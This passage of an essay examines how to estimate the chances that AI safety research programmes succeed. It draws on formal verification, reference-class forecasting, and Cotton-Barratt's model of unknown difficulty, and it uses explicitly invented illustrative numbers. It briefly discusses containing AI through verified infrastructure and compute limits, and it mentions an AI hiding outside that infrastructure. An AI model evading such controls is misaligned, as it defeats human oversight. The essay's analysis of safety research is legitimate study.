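Rice thought that people at MIRI mostly believed in one of the first two, though some critics were attacking the third. The choice of aim matters for the estimate because it changes which step is hardest. Becoming less confused is the easiest aim to achieve, but critics such as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubt that an imprecise theory can support anything several levels removed from it. Advanced AI would be that far removed if HRAD first had to inform machine learning. A theory precise enough to build from would be much harder to find, and developers would then have to use it to build their AI. If anyone could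 find a theory of arbitrary agents, it would fit whatever people built. Multiplying P(solved) for the modest aim by P(fits) for the ambitious one gives an estimate that is too high for either.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI divides its technical problem more explicitly, into three components that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and fourteen others described in 2024. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, the *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for instance that the risk of harm stays below a stated bound. Dalrymple and his colleagues thought the approach could plausibly be ready fairly soon with enough effort.

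All three components have to work for the same system, so "solved" itself has to be split into steps. The most detailed criticism of the approach is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson accepts that a verifier can work on software. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't cause it to fail. But PropCheck can't prove anything about parachutes, rocks or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so eliminating software failures would cut the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

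Extending a proof from the software to the mission requires a model of the physical world, and Dickson doubts that anyone can build one good enough for the threats that matter most. One proposal is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Google's scientists took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

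Writing the specification is also difficult. A developer who wants to prove that a chatbot won't spread misinformation has to define misinformation, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Finally, Dickson asks how a customer would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Someone would have to inspect its circuits for defects and secret alterations, which a person using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

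Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of its specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that nobody needs to verify an arbitrary system, because engineers can design systems that can be verified. He said that the laws of physics governing everyday life are already known, and that engineers in many fields are translating their models into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. He added that AI systems were rapidly getting better at writing such proofs.

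Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. His doubt was about the model and the specification, and the other commenters focused on these too. One of them described a program that never misuses its own memory, which can be proved. But suppose the owner also wants to prove that no series of innocent-looking requests from the program will ever set off an unknown bug in some old database server on the internet. The proof would have to cover every way the program could harm anything else, and nobody has a list of those ways, even though software is far more predictable than biology.

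Commenters debated the argument from physics at length, using freezing water as an example. One held that known physics, run on an impossibly powerful computer, would give the correct freezing point. Another replied that nobody has derived the behaviour of freezing water from the basic laws without consulting experiments along the way, and that this gap would make formal verification fail. The first commenter said he probably agreed about verification. A world model has to be usable, so it may be incomplete even if the laws of physics are complete.

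When questioned, Omohundro described the narrower aim of proving that software, cryptography and hardware could withstand attacks by AI, then using the hardware to limit how much computing power an AI could get. A commenter on Dickson's essay also complained that it attacked a stronger claim than the proposals made. Proving that a synthesiser will refuse to make *certain* pathogens requires a list of sequences but no simulated bodies. These narrower aims are more likely to succeed, but achieving them would solve less of the problem, since a synthesiser that relies on a list can't block a virus missing from it. Omohundro conceded that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure was potentially a huge problem, and said that his long-term designs required every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. The difficulty then becomes getting everyone to adopt that infrastructure rather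 than proving it secure.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can reason about. It cites research in which the simplification's error could be measured. This partly answers Dickson, because a proof about an approximate model can still give a bound if we know how far wrong the model is. But an error measured where the agent has experience may be a poor guide to the error in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones people worry about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority and describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct".

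*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) criticises the verifier, which Dickson had largely left alone. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper argues that once cases are complex enough in this sense, no fixed verifier can certify every one that complies with a safety policy, however much computing power it has. This rules out a universal verifier, but Omohundro's answer still holds: developers could restrict themselves to designs that the verifier can handle, though they would lose whatever the excluded designs could have done.

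That loss affects whether developers use the result. The Singapore document describes distilling parts of what a neural network has learned into verified code, and notes that this would capture only some of the network's abilities. For example, a physicist can program a rocket-steering algorithm that she has discovered, but can't write down the one she uses to recognise her mother. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a small success with distillation. A program worked out how a neural network was adding numbers and rewrote the method as ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports building verified tools but argues that building them instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would remove that disadvantage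 with a law banning general AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as countries ban medicines that lack them. Under that plan, the chance of adoption would depend mostly on politics.

### A programme with invented numbers

Suppose a donor is considering a $100 million programme that seeks a proven safety guarantee for advanced AI. The programme and all its numbers are invented.

| Event | Invented probability, given the events above it | Chance of getting this far |
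|---|---|---|
| The programme solves its technical problems in time | 0.10 | 10% |
| The guarantee fits the AI that people build | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| The developers use it | 0.5 | 1.25% |
| It averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened | 0.2 | 0.25% |

Section 5 derives the 0.10 from a simple model of ignorance about how hard the problem is. The other three figures only illustrate the arithmetic. A mathematician on the programme who says "10%" and a donor who says "a quarter of one per cent" could agree on all four figures, even though their answers differ by a factor of 40, because the mathematician is giving the 0.10 alone and the donor is giving the product of all four.

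The last figure, 0.2, depends on what would happen without the programme. Shulman argued in the 2013 thread that there were many other ways to avoid a catastrophe. He reasoned that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of not much more than human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should need less than a month. He believed that the AIs' designers could restrain them and check their work. Wei Dai doubted that such AIs would help much, because he saw the problem as largely philosophical and expected them to be better at making AI more powerful than at making it Friendly. The 0.2 is invented, and a donor will want to raise it if they agree with Dai or lower it if they agree with Shulman.

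### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier events have happened. People often estimate each step on its own instead, as if the steps were independent. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that advanced AI will be *tidy*, meaning that mathematics describes it well, and a 0.8 chance that it will be messy. In the tidy case, the invented programme has a 0.4 chance of solving its problems and the guarantee has a 0.3 chance of fitting. In the messy case, the chances are 0.025 and 0.05. The overall chance of solving the problems is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10, as in the table. The overall chance of fitting is also 0.10 (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05). But if the programme solves its problems, AI is probably tidy, and the chance of fitting rises to 0.25. An estimator who uses 0.10 for both steps gets 0.1% for the whole chain instead of 0.25%.

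Dependence can also make an estimate too high. Developers who accept the burden of a proven guarantee are probably more careful than most and might have avoided a catastrophe without it. If, to use invented numbers, the chance that the guarantee averts a catastrophe is 0.4 for developers in general and 0.2 for the careful ones, an estimator who uses the general figure gets an overall estimate of 0.5%, twice the right answer.

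A chain of steps also leaves out other paths to the same outcome. Yudkowsky had said that ambitious projects tend to succeed by routes nobody foresaw. The invented programme might never prove its guarantee but still publish a partial result from which developers learn of a dangerous flaw in their design. The programme has a 0.9 chance of falling short. Suppose that if it does, there is a 0.01 chance that developers use such a result, and that using it has the same 0.2 chance of averting a catastrophe. This path adds 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.18%, and brings the total to 0.43%. Other paths should be subtracted from the total. If Dai was right to worry that the mathematics could bring dangerous AI closer, the programme might cause a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

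Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. Someone lists many stages that all have to go right, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities together. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and assuming a 50% chance of surviving each. The weakness is the assumption that a candidate who had already survived five stages would still have only an even chance at the sixth. Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

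In the invented programme, developers have a 0.5 chance of using the guarantee. An analyst might split this step into five stages: they hear of it, understand it, can afford it, get permission and install it correctly. If each stage gets 0.8, which seems generous, the chance for the step falls to about 0.33 and the chance for the whole programme falls from 0.25% to 0.16%. With ten stages at 0.8, the programme's chance would be about 0.05%. Keeping the original 0.5 would take about 0.87 for each of five stages or 0.93 for each of ten, and people hesitate to write such high numbers about an uncertain future. The analyst can check for this problem by estimating the whole step first and then seeing whether the stages multiply to that estimate. Using too few stages can also mislead, as when readers of Dewey's 10% leave out the chance that HRAD matures.

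A single figure for each step also hides how uncertain that figure is. In 2022 an economist who posts online as Froolow examined this problem in estimates of AI catastrophe, using a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI to estimate the probability of each step. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, but around one in 20 was 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product tiny, however high the others are, because a probability can't exceed 1.

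Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% came from the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the odds together and taking a root. The ordinary average of the same products was about 9.6%, and one reader objected that this is the right average for betting. Picking the answer for each step separately also treated people's answers at different steps as unrelated, though someone who is pessimistic at one step may well be pessimistic at the next. When Froolow kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary average rose to 17.3%.

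Suppose the invented programme's 0.25 chance of fitting means there is a one-in-four chance that developers will build a kind of AI that the guarantee certainly fits, and a three-in-four chance that they will build a kind it cannot fit. The programme's overall chance of success is then 0.10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, in the first case and zero in the second. The ordinary average is still 0.25%, which is the right figure for a donor who has to decide today. A donor who used the geometric mean, which is zero, would ignore the first case. But a donor who can wait, and can cheaply find out which kind of AI developers will build, should do that before paying for the mathematics.

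## Choosing past efforts to compare with

The invented programme has a 0.10 chance of solving its technical problems. A donor could check a figure like this against the record of similar efforts. People who run projects seldom do this, even when one of them knows the record.

### The outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each team member to write down how long it would take to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on as before and finished eight years later.

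*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls a forecast based on a project's own plans the *inside view* and one based on the results of similar projects the *outside view*. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people tend to be too optimistic because they treat their own project as unique and neglect statistics on similar ones. Kahneman later gave an example in McKinsey Quarterly from his time on a team writing a school curriculum. Even the team's curriculum expert took the inside view until Kahneman questioned him about similar teams. About 60% of the teams the expert knew of had completed a curriculum. Kahneman's team finished its book, but by then the Ministry of Education had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it. Estimating whether pupils would learn from the book also required a base rate for how often completed curricula are used, which Kahneman hadn't asked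 for.

Planners of public works have a set procedure for taking the outside view. They collect finished projects of the same kind, measure how far the results differed from the forecasts, and correct the new forecast accordingly. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, calls this reference class forecasting and reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. The method suits railways and bridges because people have built many of them.

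The planner still has to decide which projects are of the same kind. Ana, for instance, could only get her 25% after deciding which 60 conjectures were similar to hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn considered a fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis. An insurer would get one chance of death by looking up men of fifty and another by looking up people with tuberculosis. Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that the problem affects every account of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

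Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The narrowest class containing MIRI's programme might be "attempts by small nonprofits to find the mathematical foundations of a technology that nobody has built", which may have only one member. A wider class has more cases, but they resemble MIRI's programme less. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does, but can't solve it for an individual case, which is what a donor considering one research programme faces.

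### Conjectures, verified software and security proofs

Famous mathematical conjectures have the best records. In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate that the P versus NP problem had about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can always find an answer quickly if it can check one quickly. Arbesman and Courtland based the estimate on how long 18 other problems had taken to solve, and a reader objected that this left out all the unsolved ones.

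In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled each year. Under that model, the average wait is 100 years, and half the conjectures are settled within 69 years. Allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, they estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. The problem was still open when 2024 ended, which is consistent with that estimate.

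Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts, which updated its list in 2020. The group counted each open conjecture as having lasted at least as long as it has so far, as medical trials commonly do with patients who are still alive when the trial ends. This gave a half-life of 117 years. The chance that mathematicians settle a given conjecture within ten years is about 10% on the earlier fit and 6% on this one, both well below Ana's invented 25%.

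Both sets of data have serious gaps. A conjecture that somebody settles in five years rarely becomes famous enough for Wikipedia, so the lists make mathematics look slower than it is. People may also forget old conjectures that nobody settled, which has the opposite effect. Hisano and Sornette thought they had too few data for a firm conclusion. The rates may also be obsolete already if AI systems can do the work. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an OpenAI model has solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

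The lists also count a disproof as a resolution, whereas a safety programme would have failed if it proved that no guarantee is possible. A programme may also need several results. If it needed three, each as hard as a famous conjecture, its chance of getting them all within ten years would be between 0.02% and 0.09%, assuming that success with one did not change the chance of success with the others.

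Verified software is closer to what guaranteed safe AI aims for. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the others may do. In 2009 its makers completed a proof that its code does exactly what its specification says. Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. At first the proof assumed that the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code, made no mistakes. According to the seL4 project, the proof now extends to the machine code. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes maintaining the proofs as the code changes.

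Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France verified a compiler, CompCert, in about three person-years. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah spent about six years of processor time trying to make it translate programs wrongly. They had found mistakes in unverified parts of an earlier version, but none in the verified part.

Counting only successes such as seL4 and CompCert would overstate how often such projects succeed. In the 1970s two American projects, UCLA Secure Unix and the Provably Secure Operating System, also set out to produce verified operating systems, and neither finished proving its code correct. With seL4, that makes one success in three attempts at a verified operating system, and the success came about thirty years after the failures. Three cases are far too few for a base rate, but one in three is a better guide than the perfect record that results from leaving out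 the failures.

The labour looks affordable. If a person-year costs $200,000, another invented figure, the invented programme's $100 million would buy 500 person-years, enough for 20 projects the size of seL4. By 2017, verification had become regular enough for researchers to work on estimating in advance how much effort a proof would need (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, 2017). But the makers of seL4 could write down what a kernel should do, and they designed a small one with the proof in mind. Their success supports what Dickson already granted about verifying software, but it doesn't resolve his doubts about the specification and the world model.

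Cryptographers have longer experience of proofs that have to withstand an intelligent opponent. One failure, besides those that MIRI collected, is OCB2, an encryption method that Phillip Rogaway published with a security proof in 2004 and that became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to break it, using an error in the proof that had gone unnoticed for 14 years. A scheme with a correct proof can fail too, as Rabin's did. Researchers had proved that the exchange of messages by which a device joins a Wi-Fi network was secure. But in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could read traffic by tricking a device into reinstalling a key it had already used. The proofs were correct, but their model of the exchange didn't cover reinstallation.

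Nobody seems to have counted what share of published security proofs fail, so these cases don't give us a base rate. But they show that an error can go unnoticed for years, even in a field where people build their reputations by finding errors.

HRAD has more in common with attempts to find a complete theory of a subject. Gottlob Frege spent decades trying to derive arithmetic from logic, until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in his system in 1902. In the 1920s David Hilbert sought an elementary proof that mathematics is consistent. Gödel's theorems of 1931, which also lie behind the Löbian obstacle, showed that no such proof is possible. Albert Einstein worked on a unified theory of physics for some thirty years and failed. But about a hundred mathematicians did classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. They announced the result in the early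 1980s and closed the last known gap in 2004.

That makes one success in four, but anyone who wanted a different answer could pick four other programmes. The count also leaves out what the failures produced. Hilbert's programme missed its goal but helped to found computer science, because Alan Turing defined a computing machine in 1936 to answer one of Hilbert's questions.

### "Heroic epistemology"

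Yudkowsky distrusted comparisons with past efforts. He had argued that any rule against Friendly AI, if applied consistently, would also have ruled out Apple and Google. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* he was willing to call his own way of thinking "heroic epistemology". On this view, people should stay engaged with the hardest part of a problem, because that is how they learn and find opportunities, and asking whether people like them usually succeed is a waste of effort. He suspected that his critics were using reference classes to enforce modesty, as if people needed permission to attempt something great.

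He offered evidence from his own life. He had written a very popular Harry Potter story and used it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought his critics would have called impossible beforehand. He had also believed that a start-up called Quixey was doomed. His former colleague Michael Vassar had disagreed, on the grounds that its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried, and Quixey had already got further than Yudkowsky thought possible. (It closed in 2017.)

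Shulman replied that Yudkowsky had picked Apple and Google after the fact. Most people who reason heroically don't achieve anything heroic, and founders who fail are overconfident just like founders who succeed. He said the same of the personal examples. Vassar had praised other people and projects in similar terms, and most hadn't done as well as Quixey. Yudkowsky had tried several ways of attracting talent, and by Shulman's count most hadn't worked.

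Shulman wanted donors to consider what they knew about particular people. He had known Mark Zuckerberg before Facebook existed, and based on Zuckerberg's intelligence, ambition and early work, he would have estimated his expected wealth as an entrepreneur at hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought a good degree from Oxford, a post in its debating society and an early job as a political adviser made someone much more likely to reach high office in Britain, but they wouldn't convince him that any particular young person would probably become prime minister. He could believe that a young star in science had a good chance of doing work worthy of a Nobel Prize. He would need far stronger evidence to believe that someone would do it ten times, because nobody ever has. MIRI's plan seemed to him to require one small team to make a series of major discoveries before the rest of the world.

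Yudkowsky asked what achievement would make Shulman abandon this way of estimating. Shulman said he would stop complaining if a small MIRI team produced two advances as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, which had changed how AI researchers represent cause and effect. Yudkowsky answered that if Shulman's view implied that one such advance was very unlikely, a single one should already make him doubt that view.

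Wei Dai usually compared Yudkowsky with philosophers who believe they have the right answer to a philosophical problem, a less flattering class because nearly all of them turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Wei Dai, 2013) argues that the design of a Friendly AI would rest on many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world permanently. Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the philosophical problems incorrectly and believe he had succeeded. He didn't mind if Yudkowsky failed to find a solution.

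Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. Dai pointed out that the answer to P versus NP fits in a single bit. Yudkowsky also said he did not belong among the philosophers, because they thought and worked so differently from him. Gary Drescher had reached the same view of free will as Yudkowsky, who would have been more worried if Drescher had spent decades on similar problems without success. Dai then asked about the inventors of utilitarianism and of Bayesian decision theory, who had all missed problems that others found later.

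Another commenter noted that people stop calling a problem philosophical once they solve it, as happened with much of physics, so philosophy's record looks worse than it should. Dai thought the problems that left philosophy were mostly ones where a proof or an experiment could check the answer, and that the problems facing a Friendly AI didn't seem checkable in this way. Another objection was that a safe AI might not need answers to these problems, since there are usually many ways to reach a goal.

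Yudkowsky's argument from Apple fails because even Shulman's lowest estimate of Apple's chance of success, 1 in 1,000, doesn't rule success out. Among a thousand young companies with that chance, about one should become enormous, and its success isn't evidence against the estimate. As Shulman replied, testing the rule would require looking at all thousand. But Yudkowsky is right that people sometimes cite a low base rate when all they have is a feeling that a plan sounds grandiose.

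Dai's comparison still gives donors a reason to discount a team's own confidence that its specification is correct, although it doesn't give the probability that a mathematical problem has a solution. Yudkowsky answered that he worked differently from the others, but nearly every philosopher in the reference class could have said the same.

### From a list of classes to an estimate

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) that people used Kahneman's term "outside view" for much more than comparison with a reference class of past cases. They also used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by guesswork, and even noting that a claim sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and that the rest relied on the good reputation of that method. He had also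 heard someone say that forecasters *had* to take the outside view because nobody had seen advanced AI arrive. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best where there are many past cases.

Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. A critical reviewer found the distinction useful and preferred to ask people what they meant by the term. Kokotajlo called that suggestion very sensible but stood by his own. Either habit would help a donor. By the standard Kokotajlo adopts, a reference class needs a fairly large sample of cases that closely resemble the one being estimated, so the four grand theories above are an analogy. Any comparison with a single problem is also an analogy, including the one-in-a-million estimate based on the Poincaré conjecture that Section 5 examines.

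An estimator who looks at success rates first can always find a class of past efforts that gives the desired answer. It is safer to list several classes, with the reasons for including each, before looking up how they turned out. The list should include failures as well as successes, and at least one class that a critic would choose. For the invented programme, the list might look like this.

| Class | Best data | What is similar | What is different | Step it informs |
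|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | Half-life of 69 years (Hisano and Sornette) or 117 years (Bergal) | Hard mathematics with no known route to an answer | Exact statements; no deadline; disproofs count | Solving the problems |
| Verified software | seL4: 7,500 lines of C in 25 person-years (Trustworthy Systems); CompCert: about 3 person-years; two unfinished systems | Proofs about working systems | Small programs with clear specifications | Solving the problems; some evidence on fit and use |
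| Security proofs | Known failures, but no failure rate | Proofs have to withstand intelligent opponents | Users can replace a broken scheme | Solving the problems; averting a catastrophe |
| Grand theories | One success in a hand-picked four | Search for a complete theory of a whole subject | No race against people with an easier goal | Solving the problems |
| Philosophers sure of an answer | Dai's judgement that nearly all are wrong or incomplete | Goals rest on philosophical assumptions | Mathematicians can check part of the work | Solving the problems, especially the specification |

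The estimator should report the range of estimates before combining them. In the post on MIRI's endgame, Dai quotes Muehlhauser's advice to use several classes and weight each by its relevance. This is reasonable, but the weights are a matter of judgement, and a single average hides how much the result depends on them. If the invented programme has ten years, its chance of solving its problems is 6% to 10% when it needs one result as hard as a famous conjecture, and as little as 0.02% when it needs three. The estimate from grand theories is 25%, and from operating systems about 33%. The invented 10% lies inside this range, but so do figures hundreds of times smaller. Multiplying the range by the other three invented probabilities, whose product is 0.025, gives 0.0005% to 0.8% for the whole programme.

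A difference between a new effort and past ones can justify moving an estimate away from the past success rates if the estimator can see it before the outcome is known and it has separated successes from failures in the past. A founder's earlier record meets both conditions, according to Shulman's account of the data. Confidence does not, and neither does a special way of thinking that everyone in the comparison group would claim to have.

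Neglect is harder to judge because it could raise or lower the chance of success. Yudkowsky compared adding researchers to a popular field with pulling on a rope that many people are already pulling, and said that Friendly AI was "not a well-tugged rope". Famous conjectures are ones that many good mathematicians have failed to settle, so the first people to work seriously on a neglected problem may do better than the conjecture rates suggest. But a neglected problem may also be one that nobody has yet stated precisely, in which case researchers have to find the right question before they can answer it. Anyone who raises their estimate for neglect should also lower it for this added difficulty.

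Most of these classes inform only the first of the programme's four steps. seL4 and CompCert suggest that a guarantee may not fit the AI that people build, since their makers designed the software to suit the proof. Engineers have had a verified kernel since 2009, but nearly all phones and servers still run on unverified ones, so the invented 0.5 for use looks high unless fear of a catastrophe or a law changes what developers do. The cases from cryptography show how a guarantee can hold on paper and still fail to prevent harm. None of the classes shows how often a catastrophe would have happened without the programme, so the donor has to estimate that from what other people are doing to prevent one.

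## Setting a starting probability from ignorance of the difficulty

A donor who finds no convincing comparison for the invented programme in any class of past efforts can instead base a starting probability on not knowing how hard the problem is.

The simplest starting probability is one half, since the donor knows nothing that favours either success or failure. But the donor could just as well list three equally likely possibilities, which would give success one chance in three: the programme succeeds, it runs out of time, or no guarantee exists. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers an option worth 8 in one state of the world and 2 in another, and a rival worth 1 and 7. If the two states are equally likely, the first option has the higher expected value, 5 against 4. Splitting the second state in two and treating all three as equally likely gives the rival the higher expected value,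 5 against 4, although the facts are the same. Ignorance of difficulty is easier to handle, because people can put amounts of effort on a scale.

### The box model

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested such a scale in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumed that every problem has a difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it completely, and that any less effort achieves nothing. He had in mind questions that need answering only once, such as whether the Goldbach conjecture is true or how to write down a concrete description of human values. For these, people don't know D even to within a factor of ten. A rough test of this ignorance is that there is no X for which one is more than 30% confident that D lies between X and 10X.

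Suppose D lies somewhere between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. Spreading belief evenly over the dollars in that range fails the test. If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, 90% of the range lies above $100 million, so a person who claimed to know nothing would be 90% sure of the last factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten gets the same share. A graph of this belief is a rectangle, the "box". The chance of a solution before total effort reaches w is the share of the box to the left of w:

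ln(w/x) / ln(y/x)

Now suppose people have already spent z without success. D must be greater than z, so the part of the box to the left of z disappears and the rest stretches to fill its place. The chance of a solution between z and w becomes

ln(w/z) / ln(y/z)

This still assumes that an effort of y would certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, dropped that assumption by introducing p, the probability of a solution by the time total effort reaches y. The remaining 1 − p covers harder problems and impossible ones. Raising the total from z to w then succeeds with probability

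p × ln(w/z) / ln(y/z)

For the invented programme, suppose that earlier work on the problem cost about $33 million. The programme's $100 million raises the total to $133 million, or 4z. Suppose also that the donor sees an even chance that a thousand times the past effort, $33 billion, would be enough. Then p is 0.5, y is 1,000z, and the chance is

0.5 × ln 4 / ln 1,000 = 0.5 × 1.386 / 6.908 ≈ 0.10

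Counting factors of ten gives the same result. The donor has spread a 50% probability over three factors of ten, about 17% each, and quadrupling the total effort covers 0.6 of one on a logarithmic scale.

The first step in the programme's chain requires a solution *in time*, but the model accounts for time only through w, the effort people put in before somebody builds a dangerous AI. If the programme could spend only a third of its money by then, w would be 2z and the chance would be 5%.

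### How much each input matters

Cotton-Barratt's *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* (2014) recommends middling values of p, perhaps between 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows the results of changing the three invented inputs one at a time, then all together.

| Input (value in the example) | Less favourable value | Chance | More favourable value | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
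| p (0.5) | 0.2 | 4% | 0.8 | 16% |
| y/z (1,000) | 1,000,000 | 5% | 100 | 15% |
| w/z (4) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 17% |
| All three | | 1% | | 40% |

The upper limit y is the hardest input to guess, but it has little effect on the answer. If the box covers three factors of ten, multiplying y by a thousand makes it cover six, so each gets half as much probability and the answer only halves. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* gives a real example from research against ageing. Cotton-Barratt asked how many times the historical effort would bring a 20% chance of success. He thought 10 times would be too little and 10,000 times more than enough, so he chose 300. The logarithms of 10 and 10,000 differ only by a factor of four, but his estimate of the research's value had changed by a couple of orders of magnitude since he last worked it out for a talk. Most of that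 change must have come from his other inputs, which included current spending and the benefit of success.

The logarithm doesn't reduce the effect of errors in p, since halving p halves the answer. It also does little to reduce the effect of errors in z when the new effort is small compared with z. If the donor counted decades of research on verified software as earlier work on the same problem, z might be $1 billion. The programme would then raise the total by a tenth, and its chance of success, with y still at 1,000z, would be 0.7%.

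### Problems that don't fit the box

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that a solution is possible. When a reader asked how long he expected to practise before a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books worked, he answered that anyone who doubts this assumption should multiply the model's result by the probability that a solution is possible. That probability falls as failures accumulate. Suppose a donor starts with an even chance that a guarantee is possible, and the model gives past work a 50% chance of having found one if it is. If that work has failed, the probability that a guarantee is possible but not yet found is 0.25, compared with 0.5 that it is impossible. The chance that a guarantee is possible is now 0.25/0.75, or one in three.

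Some problems may be solvable but are out of reach for now. Sending people to other stars might be feasible one day, but nobody expects the next few million dollars to do it, so the box should begin far to the right of z. Cotton-Barratt warned that his formula would be badly wrong for such problems, and wanted people to use it only where a solution within a decade or two is plausible, even if unlikely. Dickson and Omohundro disagreed about whether a formal approach meets that condition. If Dickson is right that a proof about viruses needs simulations of whole human bodies, the formula does not yet apply to the programme.

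A large routine task can have the same effect. Suppose we don't know how hard the mathematics of the guarantee is, but the world model also needs $1 billion of ordinary measurement and data entry. The programme can't succeed if total spending is below $1 billion, so its chance is zero however easy the mathematics turns out to be. A donor who applied the formula without noticing this would still get 10%.

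People sometimes skip the distribution and use a single best guess of the difficulty. A donor whose best guess is $100 million in total would conclude that the programme, which takes the total to $133 million, is bound to succeed. But even with a narrow box running from $33 million to $300 million, with its midpoint at $100 million, the chance of success is only 63%. Some effective altruists warn against this mistake in appeals for donations that say a cause is slightly off track and one more push would save it. They argue that the less we know about the difficulty, the less likely any particular push is to be decisive. This holds when the best guess is within the programme's reach. In the running example, success becomes as likely as not only at $33 billion, so a donor who relied on that figure alone would give the programme no chance, when it does have some chance because the difficulty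 is uncertain.

How much the programme raises the chance of a solution also depends on what others spend. If other funders would spend $100 million on the same problem anyway, the programme would raise the total from 4z to 7z and add only 0.5 × ln(7/4) / ln 1,000, or 4 percentage points, to the chance of a solution. A donor should correct for this either here or in the last of the programme's four steps, which already accounts for what would have happened without the programme, but not in both.

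### Whether problems differ much in tractability

Under the box model, every doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success. People who compare causes call this chance the problem's tractability. For the invented programme, tractability is 0.5 × ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 5%.

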